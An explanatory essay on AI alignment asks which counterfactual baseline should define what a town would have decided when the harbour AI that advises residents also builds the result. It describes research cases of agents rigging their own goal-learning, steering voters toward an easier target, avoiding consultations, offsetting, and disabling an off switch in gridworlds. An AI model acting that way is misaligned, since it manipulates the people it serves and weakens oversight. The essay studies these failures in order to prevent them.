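# Choosing the baseline world for what a group would have decided: no AI, neutral AI, or opinion frozen at deployment

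## What a group would have decided without the AI's influence

An AI system that advises a group can also change what the group decides. If the system then carries out the decision, it is acting on a choice it partly shaped. As one remedy, researchers have proposed that the system instead aim for what the group would have decided in a reference world that the system cannot affect. This could be the world as it was when the system was deployed, a world without the system, or a world in which the system informed people without taking sides. The group could decide differently in each of these worlds, in which case the choice of reference world determines the outcome.

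Suppose a coastal town has to decide whether to keep its harbour as a fishing port, build a ferry terminal, or turn the quays into a marina with flats above. The council has bought an AI system. For a year before the vote, the system answers residents' questions, summarises the engineers' reports and drafts the leaflets. After the vote, it runs the project, from the contracts to the dredging schedule. The council has instructed it to do what the town decides, and to do it well.

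Chatbots already advise some voters. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* reports that some campaigns in the 2026 US midterm elections had chatbots hold text conversations with voters, in some cases to change their minds. General-purpose chatbots usually avoid recommending candidates, but not always. In CITP Blog's *After the election, ChatGPT will (sometimes) tell you who you should have voted for* (2026), a Princeton team describes having ChatGPT users in five states ask, after the election, whom they should have voted for given a priority such as the cost of childcare. ChatGPT named a better match in 34 of 616 answers, up from 2 of 576 before the election.

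### Why satisfying the vote rewards steering it

Developers train a system like the town's by giving it a score to maximise, and the obvious score is how fully the finished harbour meets the wishes residents expressed in the vote. A marina is standard construction, and the people who voted for it will probably like the result. The fishing port depends on fish stocks, fuel prices and quotas that no project manager controls, so even excellent work may leave the fishing families only partly satisfied. The system can therefore expect a higher score if the town votes for the marina.

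However, the vote comes after a year of conversations with the AI. At the start of that year, the system's expected score is an average over the possible results, weighted by how likely each one is. The system can raise this average by getting better at delivering each plan or by making the marina more likely to win, and training on the score rewards both. Influencing the vote may well be easier, since a leaflet that opens with the marina's rental income takes no more work to produce than one that opens with the port's history. Training can reward this influence even if nobody tells the system to favour the marina and it has no opinion about harbours. The system doesn't have to lie either, because choosing which true facts to mention first may be enough.

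*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) describes the general problem that an agent which learns its goal while pursuing it can gain by pushing the learning towards whichever goal is easier to achieve. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes the same problem for individuals. In its example, Alice asks an AI assistant to help her eat healthily. The developers trained the assistant to maximise her future satisfaction, and soothing her worries about her health satisfies her more than nagging her about vegetables. So the assistant soothes her, and she goes on eating badly but is sincerely pleased with the assistant.

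In another of their examples, Bob does not want to see conspiracy theories. At each step, an AI system can either show him some, which turns him into a believer, or leave him alone. His current self rates the first exposure at −100, but once he is a believer, he rates each later one at +100. Over three or more steps, the system gets the highest total rating by converting him.

Satisfaction surveys cannot detect this incentive. Alice would give her assistant full marks, and a town that the AI had talked into building a marina might be delighted with it. A plain rule against influencing voters would not fix this, because a summary of an engineer's report is useless if it influences nobody. The rule would have to forbid some amount or kind of influence. This raises Carroll and colleagues' question, "relative to what?", because measuring how much influence there has been requires a baseline.

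### Collective will, counterfactuals and the candidate baselines

A group's collective will on a question is what the group decides through a fixed procedure, such as a vote. This definition doesn't assume a deeper general will behind the votes. The procedure is the same in every imagined world, so any difference in the result comes from what people think and know when they vote. A counterfactual is a statement about what would have happened if something had been different, such as "if the AI had been silent, the town would have kept its port." A baseline, or reference world, is the real or imagined world whose group decision counts as the true one.

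Armstrong and colleagues use an envelope to illustrate what a baseline does. If a new agent is told to pursue whatever goal someone put in the envelope an hour ago, it can't change that goal. If it is told to pursue the goal that will be in the envelope an hour from now, it can write its own. If it is told to pursue the goal that someone would have put there in an hour had nobody turned the agent on, tampering is pointless again, because slipping in a note doesn't change what the envelope would otherwise have held. An AI that serves the town's actual vote is in the same position as the agent in the second case, because it can influence the vote before it is held.

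The frozen-opinion baseline is a town's opinion on the day its council switched the AI on. A good poll that morning would measure it.

The envelope in the world where nobody turned the agent on corresponds to the no-AI baseline, which is what the town would decide if the AI had been absent or silent from the start. Opinion in that world still changes over the year before the vote, through newspapers, arguments in the pub and perhaps a bad fishing season. This change is called natural drift.

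The neutral-AI baseline is what the town would decide if the AI informed residents without favouring any answer. The AI would still answer their questions and summarise their reports.

In the restart baseline, a variant of the no-AI world, the AI stops communicating from the present moment. The comparison restarts at every step, so the baseline includes any effect the AI has already had on opinion.

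These baselines can produce different winners. Suppose that on the day the council switches the AI on, most residents want to keep the fishing port because it is what they know. Over the year the catch collapses, and without an AI the town would have come to prefer the ferry terminal for its jobs. Few residents would have opened the marine survey's appendix, which forecasts that the fish stock will recover, but a neutral AI would have told them about it, and the port would have won. The actual AI has spent the spring producing leaflets about the marina. A restart baseline that begins in June includes the opinion those leaflets created, so the marina wins.

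### How wide the gap can be

The choice of baseline would matter little if AI systems barely moved opinion. The two most informative experiments of 2026 point in different directions on how much they move it.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four preregistered experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the three experiments on political attitudes, participants rated their agreement with a UK policy stance from 0 to 100, talked by text with an AI or a human persuader, and rated their agreement again. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic. Elite debaters, including four world champions, chose their own issues and had about eight hours of paid preparation. They moved people 8.3 points relative to the control group. The AI systems moved people 4.6 points more than the debaters did,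 5.9 points more than professional canvassers, and 8.2 points more than ordinary members of the public. Among people who initially opposed the stance, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24 to 34% after talking to a human, depending on the group of persuaders.

In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. A conversation with the AI increased the average gift by about 21 pence over the control, while canvassers who had worked for a firm that used to raise funds for the charity increased it by about 7 pence.

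The AI's advantage seems to have come from the sheer volume of what it wrote. It averaged 294 words a message and replied almost at once, while debaters averaged 54 words and took a minute and a half. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it no longer had a lead over debaters, who had by then received extra coaching, and its checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to about 12. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion. In the harbour case, an AI whose job is to give residents information is therefore well placed to change their minds, even if it never argues.

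Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested persuasion beyond a single session in a preregistered eight-week field experiment, with 3,160 people randomly assigned to three groups. One group used a custom chatbot that covertly argued against their existing view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. A second used an unmodified chatbot, and a third used the unmodified chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation. Eight weeks of covert argument shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, or 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no version of the policy question. The single open conversation shifted them by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points. Because a chatbot cannot force its users to sit through open persuasion, the researchers conclude that survey experiments probably overstate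 the danger to democracies.

Tadepalli (2026) supports that conclusion, arguing in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* that the large effects found in studies have not appeared in real politics. One obstacle is getting people to talk at all. One firm told CBS News that more than 3 million campaign texts had led to about 35,000 conversations, or just over one per hundred messages. The effects also fade. When Hackenburg and colleagues followed up with their participants five to ten months later, the AI's effect among those who responded had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

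The effect in the town would probably fall above the covert experiment's in this range, because residents come to its AI to ask about the harbour, so the AI does not have to wait for a natural opening to raise the topic. A persuasive conversation in the week of the vote would have nearly its full effect, while one from the previous autumn may have almost none unless later conversations renew it (whether repetition sustains the effect is still an open question). Even a small shift can change the result. The covert chatbot pushed each person away from their own prior view, so some of its effects would have cancelled out in a count of votes. But a system with a reason to prefer the marina would push everyone the same way, and moving one percentage point of voters from one option to the other changes the margin by two points.

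The control group in each experiment also serves as a baseline, one that researchers can observe. In the study by Hackenburg and colleagues, the control conversation avoided politics, so the difference of about 13 points is measured against a world where the AI is silent on the question. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla compared their covert chatbot with an ordinary one that could discuss the policy if a user raised it. Their 1-point difference is therefore measured against a world with a normal AI, which is closer to the neutral-AI baseline, although nobody certified the ordinary chatbot as neutral. These different baselines may explain part of the gap between the two results.

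### Reach and authority

If the AI can influence the baseline, it again has an incentive to steer the group. The actual vote is fully open to its influence. The restart baseline is partly open to it, because today's opinion already reflects the leaflets the AI sent out yesterday. Opinion on the day of deployment avoids this problem, as long as somebody recorded it properly and the AI cannot tamper with the record.

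Even if the AI cannot influence a baseline, we still have to ask whether that baseline deserves authority over the town's actual residents. Suppose the mayor had tossed a coin last year and sealed the result in a safe. No AI could influence that toss, but residents would have no reason to accept it as the will of the town. They will have to live beside the harbour, and serving a baseline may mean replacing the votes they actually cast with hypothetical ones. The no-AI world also has lobbyists and misleading leaflets, so it has no special claim to purity. Hackenburg and colleagues make a related point when they write that the benefits of AI persuasion depend on what it displaces.

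Suppose two residents both wanted the port last year and now want the marina. One read the AI's summary of a structural survey and learned that the old sea wall would not last the decade. The other gave in after the AI had made about thirty claims in a long evening chat. They look identical against the no-AI baseline, because each has moved the same distance from what they would otherwise have wanted. Carroll and colleagues found the same difficulty in their formal models, where they could make the influence in Bob's case look welcome by changing the story but not the mathematics.

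## How a counterfactual puts the target beyond the AI's reach

The envelope in the world where nobody turned the agent on is an informal version of a construction that Armstrong and colleagues define mathematically. The construction works for any way of learning a goal, but somebody still has to choose the counterfactual without help from the mathematics.

### Learning a goal from a history

In each of a fixed number of rounds, an agent takes an action and then receives an observation. The complete record of actions and observations is a history, h. An environment, μ, gives the probability of each observation given the actions and observations before it, and a policy, π, does the same for each action. Multiplying these probabilities gives the probability of a whole history, P(h | π, μ). The agent doesn't know which environment it is in, so it starts with a prior, ξ, which gives each possible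 environment a probability.

A reward function, R, assigns a score to each complete history. Here there are several candidate reward functions, instead of the usual single one fixed by the designer. A learning process, ρ, determines the probability that each candidate is correct given the history h, written P(R | h, ρ). In the harbour case, there would be one candidate for each option on the ballot, and it would score how well the finished harbour meets the wishes of the people who voted for that option. The learning process would assign probability 1 to the candidate for the winning option.

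The agent picks the policy with the highest expected score:

V(π) = Σ_h P(h | π, ξ) × Σ_R P(R | h, ρ) × R(h)

V averages each possible history's score over the candidate reward functions and weights the result by how probable the policy makes that history. The problem is that the history h includes the agent's own actions, so a policy can also raise V by producing histories from which ρ yields an R that is easy to satisfy.

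Armstrong and colleagues consider a child who asks a parent whether to become a banker or a doctor. The child can ask either the mother or the father, only once, and takes the answer as final. Banking is the easier career, so the banker reward function, R_B, scores 10 and the doctor reward function, R_D, scores 1. There are four environments, one for each pair of answers the parents might give. Whether the child is really learning anything depends on its prior over those four.

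### Uninfluenceable, riggable, and the awkward case between

Suppose the child is sure that its parents agree but has no idea on what, and gives each answer a probability of one half. Asking either parent then tells the child which world it lives in. Armstrong and colleagues call a process like this uninfluenceable. By their definition, there must be some rule, η, that assigns probabilities to reward functions from the environment alone, such that for every history

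P(R | h, ρ) = Σ_μ P(R | η, μ) × P(μ | h, ξ)

The history appears on the right only as evidence about which environment the agent is in. The agent's actions can help it find this out sooner, but they can't change which environment it is in.

Now suppose the child knows that its mother will say banker and its father will say doctor. It can choose its career by choosing which parent to ask, and it asks the mother because her answer is worth 10 and the father's is worth 1. This process is riggable, because the agent's expected final reward function depends on its policy. A process is unriggable if, after any history, that expectation is the same whichever policy the agent follows from then on.

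A riggable agent will rig the process even when doing so lowers its score under every reward function. If asking the mother loses the child a point under both reward functions, the child still asks her, because that yields 9 points rather than 1. Yet judged by either reward function alone, asking the father would have scored a point higher. Armstrong and colleagues prove that for every riggable process, some relabelling of the reward functions makes the agent's best policy one that is certain to do worse on all of them than another policy would.

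In the remaining case, the child thinks all four pairs of answers are equally likely. Whichever parent it asks, it has an even chance of hearing each answer, so the process is unriggable. But it is still influenceable. In the world where the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor", the answer depends on which parent the child asks, so it can't be a fixed fact about that world that asking merely reveals.

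An agent can still manipulate an unriggable process, even though it cannot push the average result in either direction. Armstrong and colleagues give the example of a chess-playing agent. A coin toss decides which colour it plays, and it is normally rewarded for winning. Before the toss, it can choose to invert the reward, so that it is rewarded when its opponent wins. Either way, it has a one-half chance of ending up with a reward for a white victory, so the process is unriggable. But losing on purpose is far easier than winning, so the agent inverts its reward.

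*Uninfluenceable learning agents*, a forum post on these definitions, describes an agent that can either wait for a human to decide its goal or randomise the goal itself straight away. A town's AI could do something similar if it gave the port and the marina even odds in the vote. In January it could toss a coin, campaign hard for whichever option came up, and order the steel eleven months early. Each option would still have an even chance, but the coin toss would settle the outcome instead of the residents.

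The balance is also fragile, because it depends on the child thinking that the two ways its parents could disagree are equally likely. *Why unriggable almost implies uninfluenceable* points out that finding one parent's diary would usually upset that balance and make the process riggable. An AI that has spent a few weeks answering residents' questions has a lot of similar evidence about what they think.

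*Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (Armstrong, 2015) describes an earlier case of this problem. An agent thinks cake and death are equally likely to be the right thing to produce, and it can make either one cake or three deaths. It expects that if it asks which is right, the answer will be "cake". Asking is then worth 1 point, from the cake. Not asking is worth 1.5, because each death counts for half a point while the agent stays undecided, so the agent doesn't ask. Armstrong's first remedy was to require that no action change the expected future probability of any goal. He called this condition conservation of expected ethics, and it was an early form of unriggability.

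Armstrong then found a case where the condition holds but the agent still avoids asking which option is moral. The agent doesn't yet know whether cake or death is easier to make, and it expects to hear that the harder one is moral. The condition holds because the situation is symmetrical between cake and death. Armstrong therefore strengthened the condition to hold given any fact the agent might learn, which is roughly what "uninfluenceable" means.

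An AI that serves the actual vote can rig it from the first day, because it talks to the voters. *Rigging is a form of wireheading* illustrates this with a bot that guards the private part of a forum and is rewarded for letting in users who know the password. Its learning process is sound as long as it only checks what people type, but once it can also message users to ask for the password, it can tell them the password as it asks.

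### Scoring the AI on what would have happened

In these terms, the envelope from an hour ago gives an uninfluenceable process, and the envelope in an hour's time gives a riggable one. What the envelope would have held had nobody turned the agent on is again a fact about the environment, although a hypothetical one. Armstrong and colleagues' construction turns any learning process into one of this hypothetical kind:

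P(R | η_π, μ) = Σ_h P(h | π, μ) × P(R | h, ρ)

The last term is the original learning process, which may be riggable to any degree. The term before it, P(h | π, μ), is the probability that history h would have occurred in environment μ if the agent had followed π. Here π is the default policy, a fixed behaviour that the designers choose in advance and the agent need never carry out. Summing over all histories gives the probability that the original process would have settled on R. Because the agent's real actions don't appear on the right-hand side, the result, η_π, assigns reward functions from the environment alone, as the definition of uninfluenceable requires.

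To rewrite this for a vote, let μ be the town, including how each resident would respond to any leaflet, conversation or bad fishing season. Let h be one way the year could go, up to and including the ballot. Learning the goal then just means reading off the winner:

P(target is the port | town) = Σ_h P(h | default policy, town) × (1 if the port wins in h, otherwise 0)

This is the chance that the port would have won if the AI had behaved as the default describes. (Estimating that chance for a real town is a hard statistical problem in its own right.)

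As an illustration with invented figures, the AI estimates at the start of the year that there is a 60% chance the catch will collapse. If the AI stayed silent, the town would choose the ferry terminal after a collapse and the port otherwise. The target is therefore the ferry terminal with probability 0.6 and the port with probability 0.4, and the AI can't change either probability by handing out marina leaflets.

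In the autumn the catch collapses, so the target should become the ferry terminal for certain. Whether it does depends on an easily overlooked modelling choice. If the designers treated the catch as an unknown fact about which town the AI is in, the collapse makes the ferry terminal the target. If they treated it as a random event within a single environment, the formula draws the outcome again, and the port keeps its 40% even though the fish have gone. *Simplified explanation of stratification*, a post describing a forerunner of the construction, avoids this by putting all the randomness into background variables that the AI's actions don't affect.

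The construction leaves some incentives in place. The AI still gains by finding out what its target is, which is mostly welcome but could lead it to read residents' private messages to work out how they would have voted. The construction also determines only which wishes count, not how the score measures whether they are fulfilled. If the target is the port and the score is residents' approval of the finished port, the AI can still raise its score by persuading residents to like the port.

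A more serious problem is that the AI may ignore real corrections. Suppose it starts dredging at night, and residents who can't sleep demand that it stop. If the default policy is to do nothing, the baseline world has no dredging and no complaints about it, so the residents' demand has no effect on the target. *Simplified explanation of stratification* acknowledges that when people change their minds only because they see the AI behaving badly, the scheme gives them no way to intervene. Armstrong and colleagues accept a version of this too, writing that a learning process people can modify while it runs is almost certainly riggable, so an uninfluenceable one requires its designers to settle a great deal beforehand. Designers can reduce this problem by having the system plan as if its learning rule will never change, which leaves it no reason to resist when people do change the rule.

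### The gridworld experiment

Armstrong and colleagues tested the construction on a version of the parent example small enough to check by hand. An agent moves around a grid of twelve squares. Money lies one step north of its starting square and a stethoscope one step south. The father stands one step west and the mother two steps east. The banker reward function gives 10 for reaching the money, the doctor reward function gives 1 for reaching the stethoscope, and both subtract 0.1 for every move.

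The standard agent accepts the first answer it gets from a parent, and gives the two careers equal probability if it never asks. The counterfactual agent's default policy is "walk east to the mother", so its target is whatever the mother would say. Both agents learned by Q-learning, a trial-and-error method that estimates how much each move is worth. The results are averages over 1,000 runs.

| What the parents would answer | Counterfactual agent | Standard agent, by its own reckoning | Standard agent, judged by the mother's answer |
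|---|---|---|---|
| Mother banker, father doctor, and the agent knows it | 9.9 | 9.5 | 9.5 |
| Both doctor, and the agent knows it | 0.9 | 4.9 | −0.1 |
| All four pairs equally likely | 5.0 | 5.2 | 2.45 |
| Parents agree, either answer equally likely | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

When the agents know that the parents disagree, both end up at the money. The counterfactual agent steps straight onto it, while the standard agent first walks to the mother and back, because only an answer it has actually heard can determine its reward function. This detour lowers its reward by 0.4.

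When both parents would say doctor, the standard agent avoids asking. While it stays undecided, the money counts for half of 10, so it steps north and scores itself 4.9 after a 0.1 penalty for the move. If it were scored by what the mother would have said, it would get only the penalty. The cake-or-death agent behaves the same way, and so would the town's AI if it put off a consultation because it could guess the result.

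With all four pairs equally likely, the standard agent asks the father because he is nearer. It averages 5.2 in the half of cases where the parents agree, but gets −0.3 in the rest because it pursues the wrong career, so its true average is 2.45. The counterfactual agent walks the extra distance to the mother and gets 5.0.

### Any default policy will pass

The last column of the table depends entirely on whose answer is treated as correct. Armstrong and colleagues stipulate that the mother's answer is correct and measure both agents against it. They could just as well have made "ask the father" the default policy, and the calculation for that version is short.

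If the mother would say banker and the father would say doctor, making the father the default changes the target to doctor. The counterfactual agent's best option is then to step south to the stethoscope for a reward of 0.9, and the step north that used to earn 9.9 now earns −0.1. When all four pairs of answers are equally likely, the standard agent's true score rises from 2.45 to 5.2 without any change in its behaviour, because it was already asking the father. The true score of an agent that keeps consulting the mother falls from 5.0 to 2.25.

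Both versions are uninfluenceable, so neither agent can gain by tampering with its goal. The experiment is good evidence that a counterfactual agent will pursue the target its designers give it, but it provides no evidence for choosing the mother over the father, because the designers assumed the mother.

A very wide range of defaults and rules passes. *Reward function learning: the learning process* warns that "learn what the adult wants and do the opposite" is uninfluenceable. So are asking an infant who answers at random and having a goal that stays the same whatever the agent sees. The mayor's sealed coin toss would also pass.

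Armstrong and colleagues also describe a purely algebraic repair, which adds a correction to the target after each action so that its expected value never shifts. It needs a default policy too, and it can produce odd targets. Suppose the default is to skip the ballot and keep the port, and a ballot would be equally likely to favour the port or the marina. If the town holds the ballot and the port wins, the corrected target is one and a half times the port voters' wishes minus half the marina voters' wishes, so the AI would be rewarded for acting against the marina voters' wishes.

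*Learning values, or defining them?* argues that designers of procedures for learning values are usually wrong to treat the default as an estimate that can be closer to or further from what the town truly wants. It compares the question of whether a teapot is orbiting between Earth and Mars, which has an answer even if nobody ever finds it, with the question of whether Argentina properly beat England at the 1986 World Cup, after Maradona scored with his hand. The answer to the second question depends on whether you go by the official result or the rules of football, and more facts about the match won't settle it.

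A baseline raises two questions. The first is what the town would have decided if the AI had stayed silent, which has an answer, at least roughly, but one that is hard to find out. The second is whether that decision is the will of the town, and this question may have no answer to find.

### Doing nothing, or only learning

Two default policies are natural choices. The AI could do nothing, as if switched off, or it could follow a pure learning policy and act only to find out what its goal is.

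An AI that does nothing gives a baseline very close to the no-AI one, and inaction is also a familiar default in measures of an AI's side effects. But a silent AI isn't quite the same as an absent one. If a council buys an expensive system that never answers anybody, the local paper will write about it, and the row could sway a close vote. To avoid this, *Simplified explanation of stratification* suggests defining the default by some outside event that would have stopped anyone turning the AI on.

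Other AI systems are a further complication. *Good and safe uses of AI Oracles* (2017) describes a question-answering AI whose reward depends only on the occasions when its answer is erased before anyone reads it. The AI therefore predicts what would happen if nobody read its answer. This design is similar to the counterfactual construction but predates it. It fails if people respond to an erasure by asking a second AI the same question, because the first AI's prediction may then describe a world in which everyone has read the second one's answer. Similarly, silencing the council's AI does not produce a town without AI if residents ask the chatbots on their phones.

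A pure learning policy looks like the neutral-AI baseline, because a system that aims only to learn the answer has no reason to favor any particular one. It could still be dangerous if someone ran it without limits. The usual reply is that the AI only imagines following this default policy. In the most gruesome example in *Simplified explanation of stratification*, the default policy takes people apart to see what they prefer. If the preferences found this way would condemn the procedure, the AI does not carry it out, but tries to deduce what it would have found.

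A pure learner resembles a neutral AI, but it takes information from the residents instead of giving it to them. It could survey the whole town and predict every ballot correctly without ever mentioning the appendix about the fish stock. Its baseline would then record the ferry terminal as the town's will, while the neutral AI's would record the port.

Having no stake in the answer doesn't guarantee neutral questions either. *Our values are underdefined, changeable, and manipulable* cites a 1950 survey that asked Americans whether communist journalists should be free to report from the United States. Only 36% said yes when that question came first, but 73% did when it followed a question about American journalists reporting from the Soviet Union. A pure learner has to ask its questions in some order, and on an issue like this one the order can decide which side has the majority.

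Some kinds of learner would also have an incentive to campaign. If the designers reward the system for being certain of the result, it can become certain by persuading everyone to choose the same option, whichever one that is, since a landslide is easier to predict than a close vote. A designer who wants the neutral-AI baseline therefore can't rely on rewarding curiosity, and has to define neutral informing and write a default policy that informs people in that way.

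### Whether there was already a fact to learn

A reader commenting on *Uninfluenceable learning agents* suggested that optimists about value learning, such as the AI researchers Stuart Russell and Dylan Hadfield-Menell, would consider the counterfactual unnecessary. On this view, established methods such as inverse reinforcement learning, which infers people's goals from their behaviour, already treat true values as a fact settled before the AI acts. An AI can't influence a fact about the past, so designers should simply build in that assumption.

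The same reader also supplied a pessimist's reply. People construct their deepest values by reflecting over time, so those values can't cause behaviour at the start, and a method that assumes they do will infer the wrong ones. In the exchange that followed, the reader narrowed this claim to ambitious values about how the universe should go in the long run, which come only at the end of reflection. Modest values, such as having a pleasant time or staying in control of one's AI, probably do exist from the start.

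Another commenter objected that even those values already exist, implicit in the algorithm a person's brain runs. If they appeared only after long reflection, the commenter argued, people would have no reason to care about the outcome unless they already held a value that endorsed the process. The first reader answered that caring about reflection is itself one of the modest values, and that it can exist today even if the conclusions of that reflection do not.

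According to a remark added to the post, learning modest values gives the same result in many counterfactual situations, while learning ambitious values depends on the details of the counterfactual. For example, no resident wants the sea wall to fall down, whatever the AI did or didn't tell them. What residents want for the harbour does depend on the counterfactual, as ambitious values do, even though the harbour's future is a much smaller matter than the universe's. The port, the ferry terminal and the marina can each win under some baseline.

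More recent work leans towards the pessimist. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) holds that interaction constructs preferences as well as revealing them, so an AI that aims only to satisfy the preferences people express cannot tell whether it is respecting those preferences or shaping them. *Our values are underdefined, changeable, and manipulable* argues that it is a mistake to ask for the "real" opinion of the people in the 1950 survey, because most of them had soft attachments to both press freedom and their country, and the first question triggered one or the other. It concludes that any method of turning such attachments into a definite answer involves a value judgement.

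When the target is a vote, the two sides disagree less than they seem to. On the day the council switches the AI on, it is already settled how each resident would respond to each leaflet, survey and bad season. These facts are part of μ, and the optimists are right that the AI can learn them without being able to change them. But they don't determine a vote until somebody specifies the year that residents are responding to, including what the AI does in it, which is the purpose of a default policy. For example, the same resident may be disposed that day to choose the port if she reads the appendix and the ferry terminal if she doesn't.

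## Baselines in measures of side effects, and what carries over to opinion

Researchers who try to stop AI systems from causing accidental damage also need a default policy. To say that a robot damaged a room, they have to say what the room would otherwise have looked like. They have proposed several baselines and tested them on small problems. These closely resemble the candidate baselines for a town's vote, and some of their failures also apply there.

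### A price on changing things

Suppose a designer rewards a robot for crossing a room quickly, and a vase stands on the shortest path. The designer never mentioned vases, so the robot walks straight through it. Nobody could list everything a robot shouldn't break, but the designer can subtract a general penalty for changing the world. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, write the reward at each step as

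r − β × d(s; s′)

Here r is the reward for the task, s is the actual state of the world, and s′ is the baseline state. The deviation measure d gives the distance between the two states, and β sets the penalty for each unit of distance. With a sensible β, the robot walks round the vase because the detour reduces its reward very little. A robot that has to make an omelette still breaks the eggs because it can't get the reward any other way.

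Krakovna and colleagues compared three baseline states. The starting-state baseline is the world as it was when the designers deployed the agent. The inaction baseline is the world as it would be now if the agent had done nothing since then. The stepwise inaction baseline is the world as it would be now if the agent had done nothing in place of its latest action, so it includes everything the agent changed before that action.

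They combined these baselines with three deviation measures. Unreachability is how hard it is to get from the actual state back to the baseline state. Relative reachability considers every state the world could be in, and averages how much harder each one is to reach from the actual state than from the baseline:

d(s; s′) = (1/|S|) × Σ_x max(R(s′; x) − R(s; x), 0)

|S| is the number of possible states. R(s; x) is 1 if the world is already in state x, and in the discounted version it shrinks by 1% for every step the agent would need to get there. In the undiscounted version it depends only on whether the agent can get there at all. Attainable utility replaces the states with a set of other goals, and averages how much the agent's ability to achieve each one has changed.

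The deviation measure can cause problems under any baseline. Unreachability is at its maximum once the agent does something it can't undo, so an agent that has broken one vase gets no further penalty for breaking ninety-nine more.

### The sushi belt and the vase belt

The two most relevant experiments take place in gridworlds, where an agent moves around a small grid one square at a time. In one, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi towards a hungry customer at the end, who will eat it. The agent earns a reward of 50 for reaching a goal square. It can get there in the same number of steps whether or not it takes the sushi off the belt, and the designers want it to leave the sushi alone.

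Under the starting-state baseline, eating the sushi counts as an irreversible change from the world as it began. The agent is penalized for this change even though the customer does the eating, and it can avoid the penalty by taking the dish off the belt. Krakovna and colleagues call this interference, meaning that the agent blocks a change it did not cause in order to stay close to a baseline.

In the other experiment, the belt carries a vase that will break when it falls off the end. The agent gets a reward of 50 for taking the vase off the belt, and each episode lasts 20 steps. The vase would break if the agent did nothing, so it is broken in the inaction baseline. Once the agent has rescued the vase, the world differs from the baseline, and the agent is penalized for the difference at every remaining step. It can end the penalty by putting the vase back on the belt. This is called offsetting,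 which means that the agent undoes the effects of its own earlier actions to return to a baseline.

The agents used Q-learning, as in the gridworld with the two parents. Each one trained for 9,000 episodes with steadily less random exploration, then for 1,000 more with none. Scores are averages over 20 random seeds, where 1 means the best possible behaviour and 0 means interference on the sushi belt or offsetting on the vase belt. The researchers tested several versions of each deviation measure, which gave eight penalties for each baseline.

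| Baseline | Sushi belt | Vase belt |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | Relative reachability and attainable utility score 0; unreachability does not cause interference | All eight penalties do well |
| Inaction | All penalties come near 1 | Five penalties cause offsetting, two avoid it, and one avoids it some of the time |
| Stepwise inaction | All penalties come near 1 | All eight penalties do well |
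| No penalty | 0.8 | 0.98 |

Unreachability avoids interference on the sushi belt because the agent can't get back to the starting state whatever it does, so the penalty stays at its maximum and has no effect on behaviour. The two penalties that avoid offsetting under the inaction baseline count only irreversible losses. An agent with an intact vase can still break it later, so taking the vase off the belt incurs no penalty and the agent has nothing to offset.

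These are early results from toy problems, and the zeros are more informative than the high scores. For each penalty, the researchers tried eight values of β between 0.1 and 300 and kept the one that scored best on a measure of the designers' true wishes, which the agent never saw. They also gave the agent a perfect simulator for working out the results of inaction. A score near 1 therefore shows what a penalty can achieve under ideal conditions, while a score of 0 means that none of the eight values prevented the bad behaviour. On the sushi belt, interfering takes no extra steps, so even a tiny penalty can make the agent interfere. An agent with no penalty behaved well most of the time in both experiments, so the penalties caused the failures.

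The starting-state baseline did better in a gridworld where the agent could disable its off switch to finish its task. The agent left the switch alone under every penalty that used this baseline. With the inaction baseline, it disabled the switch under the versions of relative reachability and attainable utility that count only losses. Krakovna and colleagues had no results of their own for stepwise inaction in this test.

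### Effects that arrive later

Stepwise inaction can miss delayed damage. Suppose the agent puts a vase on the belt and the vase breaks two steps later. Immediately after the action, the vase is intact, as it would be if the agent had done nothing. By the time it breaks, the baseline also has a vase on the belt, and that vase breaks too. Comparing the two states directly therefore never penalizes the agent for the damage.

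To close the loophole, Krakovna and colleagues run both worlds forward. A simulator starts from the actual state and from the baseline state, and works out what would happen in each if the agent did nothing from then on. They call this an inaction rollout. The vase breaks in the rollout from the actual state but not in the one from the baseline, so the penalty falls on the action that put it on the belt. In relative reachability and attainable utility, each rollout then contributes an average value,

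(1 − γ) × Σ_k γ^k × V(state after k idle steps)

where V is the reachability of some state, or the value of some other goal, and γ is a number below 1 that gives later steps less weight.

A town's AI would need rollouts for almost everything it tells people. For example, a leaflet it delivers on Monday changes nobody's mind until residents read it on Tuesday, and by then the restart baseline already includes the delivered leaflet. The comparison also has to run until polling day, because the town's decision depends on opinion that day. Discounting would be awkward because it gives polling day the least weight, even though it matters most.

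Rollouts also assume that the agent does nothing after its current action. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, point out that an agent assessed this way can jump but can't plan its landing. Similarly, an AI might tell residents on Monday what a marina would earn and plan to tell them on Tuesday what it would cost. Monday's rollout leaves out the second message, so the AI looks like a campaigner for the marina. Lindner and colleagues suggest running the rollout with the agent's actual policy instead, which would include Tuesday's message.

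### When doing nothing is a poor default

A baseline is supposed to represent safe behaviour, but inaction isn't always safe. If an AI is driving a car on a highway, doing nothing would probably cause a crash. Stepwise inaction is especially prone to this problem because it compares each action with letting go of the wheel at that moment. The inaction baseline has the same problem if the AI took over from a human while the car was moving. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of a car carrying coffee on a winding road. The car would crash in the baseline and spill the coffee anyway, so the agent isn't penalised for spilling it. They suggest "following the road" as a better default, but say this is hard to define in a way that doesn't depend on the task.

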